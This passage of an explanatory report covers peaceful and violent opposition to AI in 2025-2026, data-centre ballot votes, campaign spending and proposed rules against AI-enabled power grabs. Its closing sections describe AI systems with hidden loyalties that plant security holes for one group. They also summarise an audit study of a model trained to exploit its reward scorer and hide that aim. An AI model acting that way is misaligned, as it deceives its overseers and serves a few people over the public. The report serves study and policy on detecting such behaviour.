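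His public defender, Diamond Ward, instead attributed his actions to a mental health crisis when he pleaded not guilty on 5 May, and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In June, police were still checking whether he had had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled the preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

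If prosecutors prove their account, the attack was terrorism, because the attacker directed violence at civilians and addressed a wider audience. The federal charges announced in April covered explosives and an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

On 12 April police arrested two people over possible gunfire near Altman's home. The incident does not belong in a count of attacks on AI leaders, though some news reports soon counted it as a second attack on Altman. OpenAI told Fox News that it had no connection with him and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his house. San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) does not mention him.

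The Arizona case is the only one of the four that looks like sabotage. On 21 June an explosion and fire at a substation serving data centres in Mesa caused $150,000 in damage. Prosecutors say a 23-year-old man suffered burns and called the emergency services himself. In October a grand jury indicted him on five felony charges, including arson and burglary. His trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. *AZ man faces 5 felony charges*, a report by the local radio station KJZZ, gives no motive. Because the substation serves data centres, the motive may have been opposition to AI, but prosecutors can prove arson without showing that.

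### How much of the opposition is violent?

Peaceful protest was far more common in the same period. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder, began a hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Reichstadter inspired Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, to start his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). Neither company responded.

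Wynd Kaufmyn, who helped to block OpenAI's door, went to jail in August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Local campaigns against data centres involve many more people than any of these protests. A report by Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns, found a "sharp escalation" in the second quarter of 2025 and growing coordination between local groups, according to Transformer.

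Bath researcher Mauro Lubrano sees the attack on Altman as part of a longer rise in violence against technology. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) writes that attackers since the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, have targeted infrastructure and people who represent technology. His recent examples include two power cuts. One near Bourges in France, allegedly caused by an anarchist cell, affected armaments factories. He blames the other, in Berlin, on a group that had earlier sabotaged Tesla. In Rome, police detained a man who allegedly planned attacks inspired by Kaczynski and ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

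These cases show that the violence extends beyond the United States and beyond people who fear extinction, but they don't show how fast it is growing. Lubrano says that nobody has built a comprehensive database of attacks on technology and that researchers have often misclassified them. Without a count, it is hard to tell whether attacks have increased or are just getting more attention. The category is also very broad, and whoever cut the power near Bourges may have objected to weapons rather than computers.

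Lubrano's claim that most opponents are peaceful is better supported. Many people worry about losing their jobs, environmental damage or losing control of AI, and few of them advocate violence. He wants governments to protect likely targets and break up terrorist networks, but to treat peaceful opponents as participants in a debate. He argues that treating them as a security threat would support the story that the most radical groups tell about the system.

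### How campaigners, OpenAI and prosecutors responded

The main campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman within days. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story, PauseAI said he had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to non-violence.

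A group under suspicion has good reason to condemn an attack, so its earlier conduct is better evidence of what it tolerated than these statements are. The Decoder reports that in December 2025, four months before the firebombing, the accused man wrote on PauseAI's forum that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Earlier in 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted ways with its new director of public engagement after it came to light that he had said burning down AI labs was the proper reaction to the risk.

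Groups that knew Kirchner found it harder to distance themselves from him. PauseAI's American organisation acknowledged organising a protest with him in February 2024, before he helped found Stop AI, and said the protest had followed its rules on legality and non-violence. Its statement appears in a forum discussion, *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (2025). Another participant criticised Stop AI for including the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win" in its response, on a day when hundreds of people feared that Kirchner might hurt them.

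After the firebombing, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomed good-faith debate but that violence against anyone had no place in a democracy (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*). In a blog post, Altman admitted past mistakes and repeated his view that AI should be democratised and that no small group of companies should control it. The Decoder notes that he had expressed many of the same views before. The attack therefore publicised an existing position that opponents of concentrated power could welcome, but there was no sign of a new concession.

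Federal officials presented the case partly as a defence of the industry. Matt Cobo, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco, promised not to tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders". But charging someone with attempted murder in open court is ordinary law enforcement. Peaceful campaigners would have more to fear if agencies began to investigate people for criticising AI companies.

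### Why Yudkowsky thinks only law could work

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the attacker's reasoning in detail in an essay after the firebombing. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. He thinks an attack on Altman is wrong, but he concentrates on why it could not work, because that argument might persuade a desperate person whom moral objections would not.

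Yudkowsky supports some use of force by states. He wants a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips for advanced AI in a limited number of data centres and supervise how people used them. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the other countries would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. His critics have called this an incitement to terrorism. He answers that a working state's use of force is predictable and avoidable, because the state publishes its rules, only a few bodies may enforce them, and people who comply can expect to be left alone. Even under an unjust law, people can usually learn how to stay out of trouble, but they can't do so if any stranger may decide to attack them.

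He next argues that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the world. Closing a data centre in one city would not protect that city from an AI built in another country. Cigarette smoke, by contrast, affects people nearby, so a city or country can make its own rules. If a product endangers only the customers who knowingly choose it, he would generally leave the matter to them and the company.

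An attack on one person or company would achieve even less. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he tried to shut it down. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would find jobs at other companies. If one company collapsed, rivals would buy its chips. If a researcher died just before making an important discovery, someone else would probably make it a few months later.

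Campaigners against other dangers can often make progress a little at a time. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, means somewhat less carbon dioxide in the air. But Yudkowsky thinks that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only give everyone slightly more time, not save 5 per cent of the people superintelligence would kill. He argues that desperation doesn't change this, just as a cruel and irrelevant act wouldn't cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent was.

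His argument is strongest where several companies have similar abilities and investors are eager to fund whoever remains. It would be weaker if one organisation had a large lead that others could not close. Even then, killing its chief executive would not stop the organisation, because it would still have its software, equipment and staff.

The argument changes somewhat for people who mainly fear AI-enabled concentration of power, because they do not need to stop every developer in the world. One country could limit its own president's control of military AI, or break up a monopoly, without waiting for a treaty, so local action may be worth more to them than to Yudkowsky. But violence against one company could leave its rivals with a larger share of the market. These opponents also want to limit the powers of an office, and killing an executive would not do that, because a successor could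 take over the same powers.

### How violence could concentrate power further

Securitisation would move decisions about AI from public hearings to classified meetings, and companies could become more secretive too. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum essay that gives 18 reasons against attacks on AI developers, suggests that companies could cite staff safety to justify cancelling outside audits or keeping research secret, and could treat employees who raise concerns as possible accomplices. It adds that payment firms and venues might refuse to deal with campaign groups, and that politicians might cancel meetings with them.

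Each of these changes would let fewer people see what an AI company was doing. Audits might no longer catch an executive who had secretly trained an AI system to obey one person, and employees who knew might be afraid to report it. A small group that wanted to seize power would benefit if the company could dismiss auditors and whistleblowers as a danger to its staff. Closer ties with security agencies would also make it harder for the public to tell whether the government was supervising the company or sharing its power.

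*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* also suggests that violence could change who leads AI development. A crisis might favour people comfortable with secrecy and quick decisions over people who prefer caution. Frightened executives might try to reach safety by building more powerful AI sooner. The essay predicts that China's government would refuse to deal with a movement it associated with violence, which would make an international agreement less likely.

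The essay offers little evidence for these predictions, and its 18 reasons all favour the same conclusion. In a reply to readers, its writer admitted leaving out the best case for violence, partly for fear of being quoted out of context. One reader pointed out that supporters of terrorism are also unlikely to identify themselves to correct mistakes in such essays.

History makes some of the predictions plausible. The British government responded to the Luddites by sending spies and troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death. But the 2026 firebombing did not immediately have all the predicted effects. Days later, PauseAI's American organisation was still preparing to meet members of Congress. Governments also have other reasons to keep AI secret, including military competition, so new secrecy after an attack would not by itself prove that the attack caused it. The evidence would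 be stronger if a company or agency that had accepted outside scrutiny ended it soon after an attack and gave the attack as its reason.

### Delay, lawless states and attention

Someone could accept most of Yudkowsky's argument and still think a delay was worth having. If a treaty might come next year, an extra month could matter. Yudkowsky concedes that stopping some research would gain a little time. The question is whether that gain would outweigh the loss of political support.

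A made-up example shows how a little political harm could cancel the benefit of delaying AI. Suppose campaigners have five years to win a treaty and a 5 per cent chance of success each year. Their overall chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 22.6 per cent. Suppose violence then delays AI by one month but reduces the yearly chance to 4 per cent because politicians no longer want to meet campaigners. The overall chance falls to about 18.7 per cent, despite the extra month. Even a fall from 5 to 4.9 per cent a year would outweigh the delay.

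The result would be different if the delay were long and the political damage small, but there is no sign that any of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 slowed an AI company. One reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why it concentrated on attacks on people and not on infrastructure. Sabotage might interrupt a company's work for longer, but rivals would carry on, and the company could rebuild with better protection. The essay also warns that hospitals and emergency services share computing systems with AI companies, so an attack meant to damage only property could kill patients.

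Another objection is that states do not always use force predictably. A government may enforce its laws selectively, grant its friends exceptions or punish people for trying to organise. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules it accused him of breaking. A critic of Yudkowsky's essay used this example to argue that force is legitimate when it follows shared rules, not because a state uses it.

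This objection matters a great deal if the government itself is concentrating power. Yudkowsky's contrast assumes a state that works reasonably well, and a president with a personally loyal army could use force as unpredictably as a bandit. But Parliament was an institution with members, procedures and some claim to represent other people. Its example could help to justify organised resistance to a lawless ruler. It does little to justify an attacker who acts alone and follows no rules that others can learn, in a country with courts and elections.

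Some defenders of violence argue that it at least makes people pay attention. The accused man allegedly wrote that if he advocated killing, he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. Risking prison does show strong conviction, but conviction is not evidence that a belief is true. Observers may also see the act as a symptom of illness, as the man's own lawyer did.

Lubrano notes that most attacks on technology go unnoticed, and that the attack on Altman drew attention because he is famous. Research on protest suggests that coverage of such an attack would focus on the crime rather than the cause. A hunger strike also shows conviction, but it puts the protester at risk rather than someone else. *The Verge* and *Business Insider* covered the hunger strikes by Reichstadter and Trazzi, although neither man persuaded the company he sat outside.

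One reader of the forum essay thought a violent group could protect peaceful campaigners from blame by keeping its distance from them, because radical environmental groups have done little harm to mainstream climate campaigns. The reaction to the firebombing suggests that this separation would be difficult. The Decoder's headline called the suspect a likely follower of PauseAI, based on his writings and the 34 messages he posted over two years on a forum where a moderator had warned him. If that is enough to connect a group with an attack, no peaceful campaign with an open forum can be sure of avoiding blame.

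### Do warnings of extinction radicalise people?

Critics of the movement think its warnings helped produce the violence. They call people who predict an AI catastrophe "doomers". Techdirt's article, written after the OpenAI lockdown, argues that the movement has to confront how its social life can turn abstract fears into threats against people who build AI. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that any means of stopping them is justified. Kirchner's alleged turn against non-violence fits this account.

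The accused man's history fits it too. He published six long posts between January and March 2026, and in one he praised a "warrior" who would kill for his ideas. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, found that he had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. These writings show that he thought about extinction and violence together before the attack, but not whether warnings about extinction gave him a reason to become violent or a crisis with other causes came to focus on them.

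Survey evidence partly supports the critics. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article by the researcher Jordyn Abrams, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear might make people more accepting of violence, or people who distrust every institution might be more likely both to fear technology and to approve of violence. Fear of technology also includes worries about jobs and surveillance, so the study does not isolate the effect of warnings about extinction. And most people who say in surveys that violence is acceptable never attack anyone.

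Campaigners reply that they cannot be responsible for everyone who hears them. Any large movement will include some people with severe mental illness, and leaders can ask supporters to stay peaceful but cannot guarantee that they will. Yudkowsky argues that a society would be foolish to stop discussing a serious danger because someone might react violently. If the warnings are accurate, silence could lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

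Altman, like the campaigners, had warned about extinction by supporting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which compared the risk from AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. After the firebombing, he suspected that a critical magazine profile of him had played a part, and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". If harsh words about AI leaders can cause violence, predictions of extinction are not the only danger, and a rule against such words would also restrict ordinary reporting on powerful people.

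Some of the language linking these warnings to violence comes from the movement's opponents. Yudkowsky complains that supporters of faster AI development have taunted campaigners by saying that anyone who really believed AI would cause human extinction would already have turned to force. He tells young activists to ask why an opponent would give them that advice. The taunt reinforces the link between belief and violence that critics consider dangerous, although there is no evidence that it influenced the accused man.

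Publicity for earlier attacks may matter as much as any theory about AI. According to Lubrano, the accused man had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione. In August 2026 Mangione admitted in federal court to stalking and killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. His lawyer has said that Mangione does not support political violence. The Los Angeles Times article *He calls himself California's Luigi Mangione* (2026) describes another man who compared himself to Mangione. That man, who complained about low pay rather than AI, has pleaded not guilty to burning down a warehouse. The two cases suggest that an angry person can copy an attack made for a different cause.

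Believing that lives are at stake is not enough to make a movement violent, as other movements show, but it can give a few members a justification for violence. Environmentalists have predicted catastrophe for decades, yet the vast majority have remained non-violent. Some opponents of abortion, however, bombed clinics because they believed they were preventing murder.

A small effect of alarming warnings on violence would be very hard to detect. Suppose ten million people believe AI may cause extinction and, without such warnings, each would have a one in ten million chance of attacking someone in a given year. If the warnings doubled that chance, the expected number of attacks would rise from one a year to two. This increase would matter a great deal to the victims, but no survey of a few thousand people could measure it, and one or two additional attacks could easily occur by chance.

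Researchers could still narrow the dispute. With a complete list of attacks, and motives based on evidence tested in court rather than on early news reports, they could compare the number of attackers with the number of people who hold similar fears about AI, climate change and other dangers. A study that followed the same people over several years could check whether those who came to fear extinction later became more willing to support violence, and whether joining a peaceful group affected that change. Experiments could randomly assign participants to receive a warning about extinction alone or with a realistic way to help peacefully. If the warning increased support for violence only when it came alone, campaigners would have a reason to include a peaceful way to help, but not to stop giving the warning.

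Trial evidence in the Altman case, such as medical records and private messages, might show whether the accused man became ill before or after he grew preoccupied with extinction, and whether people in the movement encouraged or discouraged him. But it would explain only one person's actions, not how the same warnings affect millions of others.

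## What have education, coalitions and votes achieved so far?

By the end of 2026, peaceful opponents of AI had won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, helped block or delay many building projects and made AI an issue in a national election. They had done much less to prevent AI-enabled concentration of power. Most of them campaigned about electricity bills, water or human extinction, and Congress had passed no law requiring anyone to check whether an AI system was secretly loyal to one person.

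### What people know and how they vote

Education can change policy only if people who learn about a danger then press politicians to act. In The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, a former technology adviser in President Biden's White House recalls that the public did not apply this pressure. The adviser helped write an AI Bill of Rights and negotiate an international agreement, but says the average American knew too little about AI to give officials a mandate. The second Trump administration quickly dismantled their work.

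Campaigners have tried to reach the public through statements, books and warnings from insiders. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) reports that more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a ban on superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

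It is hard to tell how much these efforts changed opinion. Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) notes that it was still about half in 2025, when only about 10 per cent were more excited. Two more years of warnings had barely changed the figure. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but the question and the group surveyed were different, so the result can't be compared directly with Pew's. By then people had also heard about AI systems breaking into real computers, and many blamed data centres for their electricity bills,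 which may have influenced the public more than any campaign did.

AI companies also warn the public, and sceptics think they do so partly for their own benefit. In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for independent tests of the most powerful models before release. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as military use. Anthropic answered that it had been asking for regulation for years. Even a sincere warning can help a company shape the rules. When Altman proposed in 2023 that governments should license AI developers, critics replied that licences could give a few companies a near-monopoly.

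People who know about AI may also not vote on it. In the NBC poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but people can call an issue major without ranking it above others. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that most respondents to a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters opposed data centres, but that data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among voters' top concerns. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

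### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. Only voters in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, went the other way, rejecting an extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers define the measures differently and count up to 44 wins for opponents of data centres.

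National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) shows that many of the winning measures were narrower than bans, though some news reports described them all as bans. A common type, especially in the Midwest, capped a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. This excludes the giant sites used for advanced AI but allows ordinary ones. Others paused construction for a period such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

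The campaign in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, shows how a small group can get a measure onto the ballot. A company proposed a $900 million data centre there in 2025. Residents filled public meetings and questioned officials until the company withdrew its rezoning request. They then worked with lawyers on a permanent 25-megawatt limit. Officials first told them they needed 155 valid signatures. The residents handed in 301, of which 192 counted, but then learned that the city's charter required 212. With hours left, they collected another 50, and officials accepted 37, bringing the total to 229. More than 76 per cent of voters backed the limit, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

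Local opponents had also blocked or delayed data center projects without ballots. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects in the first three months of 2026, worth about $130 billion, nearly as much as the $156 billion for all of 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, bases its figures on news reports, legal filings and social media. Maine's House of Representatives came within one vote of a statewide ban. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months, Fortune reports. In the next quarter it levelled off at 843, and Data Center Watch found 45 affected projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

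These totals combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine, including a $17 billion development near Atlanta that a county paused for 180 days. Data Center Watch's lead analyst acknowledges in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) that the number of disputes would have grown anyway because companies were building more.

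Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a much lower estimate. It reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The two estimates may differ because Data Center Watch also counts projects that developers withdraw under pressure before any ban exists, as happened in Upper Sandusky. Local opposition has stopped individual projects, but the industry is still growing fast.

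### Campaign money and new laws

The industry hoped to prevent regulation by spending on the elections, mainly through a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's donors, who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted a single, light set of national rules. The group's strategy was to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A rival network called Public First backed candidates who wanted stricter rules.

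NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 candidates it backed won. The industry's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

People who think company money will defeat democratic pressure can cite the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. He lost a primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, said in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) that the spending was "absolutely working". Such a defeat could frighten other politicians even if money did not cause it.

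But Public First had spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice as much as his opponents spent against him, so money alone doesn't explain the result. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the attack that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the group reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. The group also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

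Opponents of concentrated power have less reason to celebrate Public First's success, because Anthropic gave the network $40 million. A company that the new rules would govern therefore helped choose the people who will write them. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that he would prefer neither network existed, but since the courts allow such spending, he would rather some of it supported regulation.

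Democrats won both houses of Congress. The new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. Hashim expects a bill early in 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

So far the states have done more than Congress. Wiener's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report grave dangers. Bores's law in New York also requires developers to publish information about their safety procedures and disclose breaches. Some Republicans wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers an override much less likely after the election.

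### What broad coalitions gain and what they cost

A coalition can reach people who would ignore any one of its members. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

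In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised an even stranger alliance against a single company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself, despite its own warnings that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories include Soares, who wants to stop the race, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, says in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

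Some of the charges are easier to check than others. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that it also told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its AI system Claude helps to build the next. Whether its lobbying was self-serving is a matter of judgement, since a company can support regulation in general and still oppose parts of a particular bill. Some signatories run or work for other AI companies, so they have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic.

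The coalition's breadth made it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint. The coalition also included people who don't depend on Anthropic's money. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that safety groups hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund most of their field. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which could increase that influence.

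The signatories urged people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they asked for no particular law, and Soares and Verdon would disagree about what should replace it. The statement had no visible effect on Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead the next day as planned and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. More than 1,000 people had signed by late November, and the statement may yet influence legislators.

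The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, accuses the signatories of seeking to centralise power themselves. This is unfair to their motives, but some of their proposals could centralise power. Soares's organisation wants the kind of treaty on AI chips that Yudkowsky describes. The founder of ControlAI, whose leaders also signed, has proposed a single international project with the exclusive right to do the most critical research. A treaty that several governments enforce by published rules has more checks than one company does. A single project would put the most powerful AI in one place, so it would need strong checks on its leaders.

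The alliance against data centres is much larger but has a different weakness. It includes environmentalists, unions, farmers and black-led community groups, such as those that fought pollution from an xAI data centre in Memphis. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls people worried about catastrophe "a very junior partner" in this movement, because labour and environmental groups have more members and stronger lobbies. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centres until Congress made AI safe, shared its profits and protected people from higher electricity prices. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when presenting the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez focused on harms such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

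Concentrated power could drop off the agenda in the same way. Amy Acton, who won the election for governor of Ohio, supports what she calls a conditional moratorium. Companies could build data centres if they paid all the utility costs and hired only union labour, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. A company could meet both conditions and still use its data centre to gain unchecked power. People who joined the movement because of their bills would then have little reason to keep fighting.

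### Hunger strikes and blockades

Hunger strikers and blockaders hope their sacrifice will shame executives or alert the public. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded to the hunger strikes outside their offices in 2025. Stop AI's blockades led to several arrests but did not stop any research. About 20 supporters joined Wynd Kaufmyn outside San Francisco's City Hall in 2026 when she announced her sentence for blocking OpenAI's door. Gazetteer SF found that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in the city, even as public anger about data centres and AI grew.

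Stuart Russell's testimony at the trial gave campaigners a public platform, but the court ordered Kaufmyn to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, she treats the public's growing concern as a sign that her warnings are reaching people. Coxon's resignation, the hacking incidents and rising electricity bills are more likely causes of that concern, since they reached far more people.

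The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn might one day seem like the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest in 1955 mattered so much because black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, then boycotted the city's buses for more than a year. No comparable boycott followed Kaufmyn's arrest. OpenAI's employees helped to stop a $25 million political donation without a blockade, because the company's president needed their goodwill.

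### Does a blocked data centre limit anyone's power?

A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, and some analysts expected the November votes to move projects to other states. The 21 local measures in Ohio did not cover the whole state. In August, OpenAI had secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a single planned site in Ohio, as much electricity as 320 data centres at the 25-megawatt limit would use.

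Local limits could help the companies that are already ahead. National Law Review notes that existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. If computing power becomes scarce, a newcomer will find it harder to challenge a company that secured its supply early. Even a limit that slows every developer equally leaves the same company in the lead.

The votes may still be useful in other ways. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term pauses might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. A delay on that scale would give legislators more time to write rules before AI could replace most workers. The campaigns have also taught thousands of people how to organise. Their opposition goes beyond defending their own neighbourhoods, since a survey reported by Fortune found that just 8 per cent of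 Americans who oppose data centres live near one. But the extra time and organisation will limit concentrated power only if campaigners use them to win rules about who controls AI.

### Rules aimed at concentrated power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar propose such rules in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power. They want to make it hard for anyone to build AI systems with secret loyalties, keep the best AI to themselves or command an army of machines without legal limits.

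An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if someone has trained it to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. It might write secure software for years, then leave a security hole when the person or group it serves needs one. If it helped to train later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An auditor would look for a hidden loyalty by examining the training data and records of who changed the system, studying its internal workings, and testing how it behaves when a powerful person's interests conflict with the law.

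In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find something similar. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams could inspect the model and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. This suggests that a law on audits should guarantee access to the model and its training data. Even with that access, auditors might not succeed against insiders who had carefully destroyed the evidence.

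Auditors also have to know that a system exists. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. An executive could therefore have an AI workforce that rivals, legislators and most of the staff knew nothing about. A law could require companies to tell a regulator what their internal models can do, how much computing power they use and who may give them orders. California's law does part of this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. But it defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage to property, so a quiet seizure of power might not count. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate committee responsible for AI, wants independent audits before release, but these would miss any model that a company kept to itself.

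Rules for military AI would try to preserve the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. Congress could require the armed forces to buy only systems that refuse clearly unlawful commands, such as an order to shoot peaceful protesters or keep a president in office after an election defeat. The systems could log their orders in a record that commanders cannot erase, and no single official would be able to retrain them. It is harder to decide what the systems should do when lawyers disagree about whether an order is legal. A system that refused too many orders could fail in a real war, while one that accepted any order with a plausible legal excuse would offer little protection. Congress could start with the clearest cases and require human approval for the rest.

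Wider access to AI would prevent one group from having abilities that nobody else can match. Governments could break up monopolies, pay for public computing power or encourage companies to publish their models. But publishing a model also gives it to criminals. A safer option is to guarantee equally capable AI to courts, legislatures, auditors and opposition parties, which would help them check what governments and companies do. This would not help much if the AI came from the company they were investigating, unless independent auditors had tested it for hidden loyalties.

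The successes of 2025 and 2026 have only begun to produce rules of this kind. The state laws on transparency and whistleblowers come closest, because they could help outsiders discover an attempt to gain power. The new Congress could do more, but so far the election has only given campaigners access to lawmakers.

### Slow legislatures and weak pledges

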